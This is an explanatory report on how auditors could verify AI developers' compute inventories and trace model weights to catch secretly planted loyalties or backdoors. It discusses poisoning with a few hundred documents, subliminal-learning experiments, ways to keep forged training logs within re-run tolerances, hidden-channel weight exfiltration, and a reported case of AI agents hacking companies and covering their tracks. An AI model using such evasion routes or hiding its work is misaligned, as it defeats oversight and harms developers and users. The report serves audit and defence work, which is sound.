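Baker and colleagues suggest that an international agreement could require cloud companies to report violations on their machines, which would give them a stronger reason to look. A cloud company is likely to notice a violation before an outside inspector does, so failure to report one could be a sign of complicity. However, the proposal covers work on thousands of chips, and a provider could hardly be expected to recognise a five-day fine-tune as suspicious.

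### Counting chips from the factory

Shipping records allow another check. The auditor takes the number of accelerators that suppliers say they delivered to a developer and tries to account for each one:

shipped = installed + in repair + sold on + unexplained

Scrapped chips can count as sold on if a recycler gave a receipt for them. Suppose suppliers report 12,000 accelerators. The auditors find 11,500 installed and 260 in repair, and the developer has receipts for 190 that it sold. That leaves 50 unexplained, or 0.4% of the total, which could do the employee's 7,680 accelerator-hours of work in 6.4 days.

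The supplier's list also solves part of the completeness problem, because every chip has an entry on it, including any that the developer has hidden. The auditor can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 50 of the 12,000 are missing and the auditor asks to see 300:

chance of choosing at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 12,000)^50 ≈ 72%

If only eight chips are missing, a typical number for one server, the chance falls to about 18%. A developer might also borrow back a chip it had lent out, so the auditor should give as little notice as possible.

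Baker and colleagues propose something similar for international agreements. Inspectors would check the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, possibly with the help of video cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers. A registry of every chip's owner would make this easier, though they don't think it strictly necessary. They would consider exempting people with small quantities, and they expect difficulty with chips already in circulation, which somebody would have to trace after the fact.

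The idea is plausible because few companies make these chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a registry could exclude almost all of the electronics industry.

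The count can go wrong at each sale. If a distributor buys 1,000 chips lawfully and passes them to a smuggler, the manufacturer's records still balance, and the gap appears only in the distributor's records. The unproven claims that DeepSeek used smuggled chips would fit this pattern. Auditors would have to check the buyers as well as the manufacturer.

This test never flags rented machines. The 64 accelerators the employee rented belong to the rental company and are installed where its records show. They were never delivered to the developer, so they can't show up as missing.

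### Finding undeclared data centres

An auditor could also look for the buildings. Baker and colleagues describe finding them through satellite and aerial images (including infrared, which shows heat), news reports, social media posts, and records from companies that supply data centres with equipment. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. During construction, they could also compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms.

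They treat all of these as supplements to stronger methods, because somebody could get around them. A data centre could be underground, underwater or inside a building that looks like something else. Hiding it may create other risks, though. Few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, and the staff of any company hired to do so could report the project.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about looking for buildings and argue for tracking the chips instead. A site with 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think that is too little for power use to reveal the site. About 500 data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, and a site could hide among them. Some newer chips need liquid cooling, which might look distinctive, but a state could probably disguise that too.

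A site of 5,000 H100s can still matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and twenty such sites would have 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart guess that a state determined to break an agreement would accept a cost increase of, say, 30% to split up the work in this way. Looking for data centres would also waste time, since more than 80% of data centre power went to uses other than AI when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

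These arguments assume that a government is hiding the data centres. A private developer needs contractors, building permits and a grid connection, and it can't put its chips on a naval base. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centres may be enough for domestic regulation. It could also help find an affiliate's undeclared cluster, and the gigawatt site that DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia would be hard to miss in satellite images.

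But a rented server is far too small for these methods to detect. The table uses Scher and Thiergart's figures for power and homes and scales them to the other two sites.

| Site | Power | American homes using as much | Work done | Would satellites or power data help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s for 30 days | 120 MW | 110,000 | 72 million accelerator-hours | Probably |
| 5,000 H100s for 30 days | 6 MW | 5,500 | 3.6 million accelerator-hours | Probably not, if a state is hiding it |
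| 64 rented H100s for 5 days | 0.08 MW | 70 | 7,680 accelerator-hours | No |

Unlike the other sites, the smallest is in a well-known commercial data centre, where its 64 machines sit among thousands of other machines that customers rent for ordinary reasons. Even a complete map of the world's data centres would not show which job those 64 machines were running.

The case in the middle row is likely to get harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that each year training methods become about three times as efficient and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends held, a training run that needs 6 megawatts today would need about 0.26 megawatts in two years.

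People are a better source of information about large projects than small ones. Baker and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews, because it is hard to keep hundreds of people quiet. They count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They doubt this works for small-scale use of a powerful model, which needs few people. An employee who fine-tunes a model on a rented server might not need to tell anyone.

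### What the chips themselves could report

If outsiders can't find small numbers of chips, a proposed method called location verification could perhaps show roughly where they are. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. The distance is only an upper limit, since a slow connection makes the chip look further away than it is.

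The main weakness is the key, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the key.

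Governments are interested in chip location because it helps enforce export controls. It would help an auditor much less, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A location check would correctly place the 64 rented accelerators in Texas, for instance, without identifying the customer.

Verifiable cluster configuration would show which chips are connected to one another. Training a large model requires fast connections between many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting those connections so that an outsider could check, or limit, how many chips work together. An auditor could use this to find a group of machines in a known data centre that the developer had left out of its list. But limits meant for large training runs would leave a lot of room for fine-tuning. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, each group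 of 128 chips has fast internal connections and a slow link to the outside, and the employee's job would fit into half of one group.

A third idea is for chips to record what they do. Baker and colleagues describe certificates, signed by the hardware, stating that a particular model came from particular code and data. A limited version already exists. The difficult part is ensuring that nobody can delete a certificate or run a job without one. They outline a way to do this with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. If every rental company used such chips and kept the certificates, an auditor would at least have a record of the hidden job to look for, but somebody would still have to persuade the company to search for it.

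None of this is ready for an audit that has to withstand a determined cheat. Chip makers have sold chips with some of the necessary security features for several years, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. If the flaws are in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

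Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's protected mode didn't yet work across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. They were confident that some form of their enclosure was feasible but listed several technical problems that engineers still had to solve. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

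The most promising use of this hardware may be to protect the weights. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, a chip would encrypt a model's weights before they left its enclosure, and only approved chips could decrypt them. If an employee copied the file to a rented server, the server couldn't use it, and the auditor wouldn't need to find the server. Baker and colleagues think hardware like this might make it possible to check even small-scale uses of a powerful model.

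Much would depend on who approves the chips. An executive with that power could add 64 rented accelerators to the list, but the approval would leave a record, and an auditor could compare the approved chips with the compute inventory.

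## Fourth view: trace the weights instead of counting machines

On the fourth view, the auditor traces the weights that go into released models instead of looking for the rented server. An employee who fine-tunes a copy of a model on 64 rented accelerators doesn't harm the developer's customers until the altered weights, or something made with them, get into a model that people use. Staff could train a model in thousands of places, but a developer releases only a handful of models, so it may be easier to watch what goes into those.

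### Why getting back in is hard

Banerjee reaches the same point from the attacker's side. He thinks planting a loyalty in a private copy may be easy, and the main difficulty is making that copy the company's primary model. He imagines a developer that stores its models as named files in the cloud. An attacker could overwrite the primary model's file, break into the systems that deploy models, or persuade colleagues to adopt the altered version. He considers all three hard and likely to expose the attacker. His best guess is that persuasion is easiest, because the attacker could present the altered model as a breakthrough in some useful ability.

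An auditor should worry about persuasion because nobody else would need to break a rule. The colleagues would test the model, like it and approve it. Banerjee recommends sign-off from several independent teams, with a permanent record of each approval. He also suggests that companies shouldn't adopt any single team's finished model. Instead, each team would contribute its methods, and a shared process would use them to train the new primary model. A developer that worked this way would never accept a team's weights, so it would have no use for a finished model from a rented server.

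Many developers may not have such a gate yet. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, sets out three levels of protection. Under Plan C, the company only tests the finished model for hidden behaviour. Under Plan B, it also stops anyone from swapping a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Under Plan A, it also tracks all the training data in a tamper-proof way. The note's author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, where swapping in a disloyal model is probably the easiest attack, but this is not based on a survey.

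### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record connects the model that customers use to everything that produced it. Building and checking one takes five steps:

1. Hash each checkpoint. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one number in the file changes the string completely.
2. Sign the hash. A person or system uses a secret key to sign a statement that contains the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the format that *Sentry* (2025) adopts, the statement lists each file with its hash, and a log of signatures lets outsiders verify it later.
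3. Link the checkpoint to its parent, its data and its run. The statement also names the hash of the checkpoint that training started from, the hash of the dataset, the code version, the settings and the job. Software developers already do something similar with a system called in-toto. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how its signed links let a user check that the expected steps produced the file they received.
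4. Re-run a sample. The auditor picks pieces of the declared training, repeats them and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.
5. Compare the deployed weights with the last approved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically for models in service, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces.

The first two steps are easy. According to a reference in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its catalogue. But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody saved it. *SCOUT* (2026), which deals with faulty chips, gives an example that involves no deception. If a chip makes an undetected error during training, the saved checkpoint contains the error and its hash still matches.

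The third step is less mature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) identifies a lack of efficient ways to link signed statements about training data to the resulting models. Storage is another obstacle. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally save a snapshot at every training step, but they expect this to create major bottlenecks. For a one-terabyte model, a run of 100,000 steps would need 100 petabytes for the weights alone. Saving a snapshot every 100 steps would cut that to one petabyte.

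The last step is harder to check because developers often compress a model before they serve it. They usually do this by quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer digits and so gives the served file a different hash from the approved checkpoint. The auditor can treat the compression as one more link and check it by repeating it. Developers may also add small files of extra weights, called adapters, when the model runs. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could add a backdoor's trigger to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The approved record should therefore cover the prompt and any adapters as well as the main file.

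### A chain with one bad link

Suppose an auditor receives the record of a model with five checkpoints. A is the random starting point, B comes after pre-training, C after fine-tuning, and D after reinforcement learning. E is the compressed version that customers use. Every hash matches, every signature is valid, and the servers are running E.

The developer saved the weights at regular intervals, which divides each run into segments. The auditor re-runs some of these and calculates:

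gap = distance between the re-run weights and the recorded weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

The gap is rarely zero, even when everyone is honest. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a correct computation may not match exactly when repeated. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose repeated tests on the developer's machines give gaps below 2%, and the auditor then finds the following.

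| Link | Declared process | Segments re-run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Pre-training, 1,000 segments | 20, at random | All below 1% |
| B to C | Fine-tuning, 12 segments | All 12 | Below 1%, except 38% in segment 9 |
| C to D | Reinforcement learning, 40 segments | 10, at random | All below 2% |
| D to E | Compression | The whole step | Exact match |

The declared data and code don't produce the checkpoint at the end of segment 9. Somebody may have fine-tuned the model on rented machines and saved the result under the name of the expected checkpoint. Segments 10 to 12 reproduce because they started from the altered weights and followed the declared data and code. The auditor has found the alteration without knowing that the rented machines exist. Neither compute accounting nor a letter to a cloud company could have found it without that knowledge.

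There may also be an innocent explanation, such as an engineer restarting a crashed job with a corrected data file and forgetting to update the record. The auditor can ask for that file and run the segment again. If the segment still doesn't reproduce, the developer should go back to the end of segment 8 and repeat everything after it, since C, D and E all inherited the change.

The auditor caught this because the fine-tuning run was short enough to repeat in full. If the bad segment had been one of the 1,000 in pre-training, a random sample of 20 would have had a 2% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues discuss this as a "glue-ing" attack, in which somebody joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one. They recommend re-running a few segments and also checking every segment with tests that take little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in how far the weights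 moved.

An attacker might also keep each gap within the tolerance. If the auditor accepts gaps below 2% of a segment's movement, the attacker could push the weights 1.5% off course in every segment, always in the same direction. Over 1,000 segments, that adds up to 15 segments' worth of movement, while ordinary rounding errors would mostly cancel out. Later training might undo some of this, and the attacker would need control of the whole run, but an auditor should still check whether the gaps all point the same way.

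### How proof-of-learning developed

Researchers have worked on the fourth step for several years. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a developer who hashes all the training batches into one structure and lets the verifier choose which to check. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues generalized the idea. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with a list of the data used in each interval, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier repeats some intervals and compares the results with the saved weights.

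The method was originally meant to settle who owned a model. The owner would have the log, and a thief who had copied only the final weights would not. It is an awkward fit for an audit because the person with the log may be the one cheating. Shavit adapted it to checking compliance with rules on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), where he explains that an auditor can't simply repeat the whole run because that would take as much computation as the original.

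According to *SciCheck* (2026), an attacker can use less compute than honest training requires to construct a log that passes the proof-of-learning check. A log could therefore reproduce well and still describe training that never happened.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. It proposes two main safeguards. The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so nobody can pick a convenient starting point or data order afterwards. The auditor also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the developer says it was just trained on, because models temporarily memorise recent examples. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

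Baker and colleagues call these defences powerful but say that researchers have done only limited testing and that someone could invent a new attack. The seed also doesn't work well for reinforcement learning when the model generates its training data as it goes, because nobody can shuffle data that doesn't exist yet. This is a large gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

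Another problem is that planting a secret loyalty may take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 poisoned documents of about 1,150 tokens each, under 300,000 tokens in total, were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues argue in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data could miss an insertion this small because both rely on approximate matches.

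Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn remove the approximation with software that makes different kinds of chips produce identical results, bit for bit. For example, it forces every chip to add numbers in the same order. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and recorded a hash after every step. Anyone can repeat a single step on ordinary hardware, including an Apple laptop, and must get exactly the published result. Since no single machine could repeat the whole run, they want many volunteers to check different steps.

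Training took 48 Nvidia H100s about 29.5 days, or roughly 34,000 accelerator-hours. The software ran about five times slower than a well-optimised ordinary version, and the company trained on about a tenth as much data as the makers of a comparable open model. Frontier developers are unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for a main training run, but they might accept one for a short final fine-tune. The 7,680-hour job from the earlier example would then take 38,400 accelerator-hours, about 0.5% of what a cluster of 10,000 accelerators can do in a month. Nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a frontier model, and Gensyn keeps the software proprietary, so an auditor would have to trust it or get permission to inspect it.

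Exact reproduction proves that any poisoned documents are among the files the auditor has. It doesn't show whether the declared data is harmless, because somebody still has to recognise those documents.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster

An auditor could record all the traffic at the edge of a data centre instead of examining each run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and hashes all the traffic. The developer keeps the original data, and the auditor receives only the hashes. Later, the auditor can pick a hash and require the developer to produce the data behind it in a secure facility. A replay there shows whether the declared work explains the data. If a developer misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200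 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The device also makes it harder to hide messages in ordinary traffic. It overwrites unused fields in each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so nobody can signal through their timing. Someone could still hide messages in the model's answers, because AI output varies slightly between runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They have not yet built the device, and they assume that somebody also guards the building to prevent other connections.

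They say that preventing undeclared compute is "fully outside of the scope" of their work. The device shows what crossed the edge of a known cluster, but nothing about clusters the auditor doesn't know about. It might still help an auditor trace the weights, because weights sent to a cloud company would produce hashes that no declared work explains.

The proposal is weaker on what enters the cluster, which matters more for a loyalty than what leaves it. Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on outgoing data and don't try to limit hidden messages in incoming data. An altered model could return as a small adapter, or as a file of training examples that looks like any other. The auditor would have a hash of that file and could ask to see it, but would need a reason to suspect it.

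### When the loyalty returns as data

A weight record can reproduce even if the loyalty came in through the training data. Suppose an employee fine-tunes a copy of the model on rented machines and never brings the weights back. The employee instead uses the copy to write training examples and adds them to the company's dataset, and the declared pipeline trains on them. Every step in the record still reproduces, because the company did train on that data.

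This would be easy to catch if the examples mentioned the principal, but they may not have to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 3. It has four stages:

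1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the right format, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

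Before training, 8.9% of the Qwen model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, up to 50.4% did when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and up to 97.9% did when both used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. The students learned through LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. Without one, the student that had reached 50.4% mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. The researchers didn't see it in Meta's Llama 3.1, and they conclude that the effect is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

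A liking for wolves is much simpler than a loyalty, and Banerjee doubts that the signal is strong enough to carry something so complex. Banerjee and Aarne note that the effect works only if teacher and student come from the same base model, but an employee with a copy of the company's own model would meet that condition automatically. A company that used the same system prompt in training and in its product would also supply the matching context.

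So the experiments show that reading the data may not be enough, but they don't show that somebody could plant a secret loyalty this way. Forethought suggests that researchers test a more deliberate version. An attacker would make a loyal copy of the model, measure how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking examples that push the original in the same direction. If this works, it would depend much less on luck.

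Banerjee and Aarne's main remedy is to record which model generated each synthetic example, so that a dataset has recorded parents, as a checkpoint does. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could hand over the program that generated the data, so the auditor could regenerate a sample with the declared model and see whether it matches. An attacker could avoid this check by claiming that a contractor's staff wrote the examples, so the auditor would have to ask the contractor.

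### Old checkpoints, false records and copies that stay away

An auditor also can't see from a chain of checkpoints what training happened before the first one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a trust that would license training data, raises the case of a developer that trains on a private dataset first and then on the approved one. If the record begins at the second stage, an auditor could reproduce everything in it and still miss the private dataset. Choi and colleagues' committed random seed solves this for a model trained from scratch. But developers often build new products on older models, and some start from weights that another company published. The auditor should then state where the chain begins and treat the starting checkpoint as unexamined.

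Signatures are similarly limited, because a valid one shows which key signed a statement but not whether the statement is true. Until chips can reliably sign such records themselves, the records come from the developer's staff, and someone on that staff may be hiding the training. The auditor can make forgery harder by collecting the hashes during training and choosing which segments to re-run only afterwards. A forger would then have to prepare a false history that reproduces in every segment, and couldn't rewrite it later.

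The fourth view also assumes that the harm has to pass through the model the auditor is guarding. A customer that holds a developer's weights could alter its copy and serve it to thousands of people without sending anything back to the developer, whose record and servers would still be correct. An auditor who obtained the altered copy might not recognise it from its hash, which would look nothing like the original's. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models develop, suggests also storing fingerprints or watermarks of each model, which could show that one model descends from another after fine-tuning.

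An altered copy could also do damage inside the company. An engineer might use a loyal copy on a private server to write code for the company's training system. This would change the pipeline's code without introducing altered weights or poisoned data. Forethought's worst case is of this kind, with a loyal model doing the company's research and making sure that its successors share the loyalty. An auditor could re-run the training exactly and get the same loyal model, because the tampered code is part of the declared recipe. Reviewers would have to find the problem by reading the code.

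### What still needs a list

With a good provenance record, an auditor wouldn't need to find the machines in the case that is hardest for the other three views. If altered weights return to a product whose full chain the auditor can check, the auditor doesn't need to know whether the work happened on an affiliate's cluster, through a reseller or on an account charged to an employee's credit card. At present, this applies mostly to short runs that an auditor can repeat in full.

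The auditor would still need two lists that are hard to complete. The first covers the models people use, including internal tools and copies in customers' data centres. It should be easier to compile than a list of machines, because a model with many users is hard to hide, but the auditor could still miss a private copy with one user. The second covers the sources of the training data. For synthetic data, the auditor would have to identify the machines that generated it. The narrower inventory suggested under the second view, built around machines that have held unreleased weights, would therefore also have to include machines that produce training data.

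Researchers could test whether even that inventory is necessary. Forethought proposes contests in which a red team tries to plant hidden behaviour and a blue team tries to detect it. In this test, the red team would get a copy of a small open model, some rented machines, and the right to submit data, code and checkpoints to a declared training pipeline. It would win if the final model showed the loyalty in new conversations and the blue team had cleared the model. Every blue team would receive a complete provenance record, and half would also receive a full inventory, with logs of the red team's rented machines. Some runs should contain no attack, to show how often each group of blue teams raises a false alarm.

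If the two groups caught the same number of attacks, an auditor with a good provenance record could stop looking for machines. If the second group did much better, the contest would show which attacks needed the inventory to catch. Attacks that use the data route seem the most likely to need it. Each group would need about 60 attacks to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence. That is affordable with small models, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter one that Lamerton and Roger made loyal to a politician. Forethought would then let the red team study the blue team's methods and try again, which matters here because a real insider might know exactly what the auditors check.

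## How much an inventory can prove, and against whom

An auditor who matches invoices, logins and suppliers' records has a fair chance of finding an account the developer has forgotten, but one that somebody is deliberately hiding is harder to find. The four views differ most on who they assume is hiding accounts, and on how far anyone can show that a list of compute is complete.

### One employee, a small group or the leadership

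The table compares four kinds of evidence against three kinds of concealer. The ratings are rough judgements that rest on reasoning, not on tests.

| Evidence | One employee | A small group | Leaders with a supplier's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger and bills | Weak, because a personal card or free credits leave no entry | Fair, unless one of them works in finance | Weak, because they can book the cost as something else |
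| Supplier's records | Good, but only if the auditor knows which account to ask about | Good, on the same condition | Weak at that supplier, fair at others such as the chip maker or the power company |
| Provenance record | Good, if the altered weights come back and the employee can't edit the record | Fair, unless one of them maintains the record | Weak, unless somebody outside holds copies of the hashes |
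| Staff | Weak, because nobody else has to know | Fair | Good, because many people have to help |

Company records are less reliable when the person hiding a cluster is more senior, but staff are more likely to expose a scheme that involves more people. An executive who wants a hidden cluster needs people to negotiate the lease, install the machines, pay the bills and run the jobs. If each person who knows about the cluster has a 5% chance of telling an outsider within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is 23% with five people, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100.

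Real people don't decide independently whether to report. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. An executive would pick loyal ones and could tell everyone else involved a cover story. A technician who installs 500 accelerators for "a confidential customer project" wouldn't know there was anything to report.

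The best way to check an inventory depends on whom the auditor suspects. If the main concern is one disloyal engineer, tracing the weights works best, because letters to suppliers will mostly miss the engineer's private account. If the concern is the chief executive, evidence from outside the company matters more, because the developer's ledger and provenance record both come from people who report to the suspect. A supplier involved in the scheme can also answer the auditor's letter falsely, as bank employees allegedly did for Wirecard. The auditor would then need records from companies that have no part in the scheme, or a person willing to talk.

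The culprit may also not be an employee. Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. In a fictional scenario they set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters, and then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass those filters. The access logs would show the accounts of engineers who knew nothing about the attack, and their honest answers in interviews would not help investigators.

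The attackers in this scenario also do no hidden training, so an inventory would not help. Something similar has happened on a small scale. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public repositories in 2025, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

An AI agent that hides its own work is a newer possibility. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR story, reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies over the summer and tried to cover their tracks. An agent with a company login and a budget could presumably rent accelerators as easily as an engineer. Rewards for whistleblowers wouldn't influence it, so the auditor would have to rely on spending limits and logs that the agent can't edit.

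### Interviews, whistleblowers and bounties

People can tell an auditor about machines that appear in no record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective and able to check many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. Baker and colleagues say both methods are simple and have precedents, but they think the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. They expect interviewers to catch lies mainly through inconsistencies. Better lie detection might help, though they warn that people could abuse it.

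To check an inventory, the auditor could ask each engineer separately which providers they have used in the past year, where they run jobs when the main cluster is full, and who approves a new account. Honest engineers would probably mention several accounts that the inventory lacks. An engineer who lies has to give answers that fit what colleagues will say in later interviews.

The auditor must be able to choose whom to interview. If 5 of a developer's 40 infrastructure engineers know about a hidden cluster, an auditor who interviews 10 at random has a 78% chance of speaking to at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 10, the chance could be zero. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to interview staff. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can, in many cases, choose which staff the assessors speak to in its embedded assessments.

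Apollo's terms at OpenAI require its assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to HeadTopics. This rule may be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but an engineer who suspects an executive could not approach Apollo in confidence.

Engineers could go to a regulator instead. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) describes OpenAI's January 2026 policy on raising concerns. The policy bans retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith, provides anonymous internal channels, and lets staff go to regulators, police and legislators without telling the company. It also treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as a violation, and Diario TI's account doesn't mention private evaluators. SB 53,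 California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company, but not those who tell a private auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose paying people who reveal unaccounted-for compute, but only at AAL-4. Such payments could make staff more willing to come forward. The closest model is probably the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. A hidden fine-tune may lead to no penalty, so a bounty for compute would need its own fund.

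The bounty would also have to be large to attract the people who know most. An engineer at a frontier developer may own shares worth millions of dollars and fear losing some of them in a dispute. A billing clerk at a cloud company or a technician at a data centre has less at stake with the developer and may know as much about the machines, so the bounty should be open to suppliers' staff. Including them matters most when a supplier is helping to hide the cluster.

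A bounty can also encourage cheating. If a developer paid $5,000 for every unlisted account, somebody could open one, leave it off the list and report it. The rules should exclude accounts that the claimant opened or helped hide, although paying a minor accomplice may sometimes be the only way to learn about a serious case. Small rewards for forgotten accounts would improve the list and get staff used to reporting.

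### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

Staff may be reluctant to help an auditor if they aren't sure what the company allows them to say. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how that uncertainty can arise, although nobody involved has alleged hidden compute.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and confirmed on 1 October that it had let three people go. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who was helping METR with the logs. According to the report,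 OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with him, and the company dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company refers to a "breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers published. The company said it hadn't fired them for raising concerns and never fires anyone for that. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that staff didn't have approval to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason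 for the firings.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say they stayed within their job mandates and that the company was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. According to AP's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

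Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's inbox, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, so the reason for the dismissal is still not public.

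The published evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach, and the researchers say nobody has given them the reasons in writing. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

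The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and METR is one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November, though on narrower terms than it had proposed. Their other fear is harder to check, but Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If that's true, audits will suffer even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, because an engineer who notices an odd cloud account won't know those reasons.

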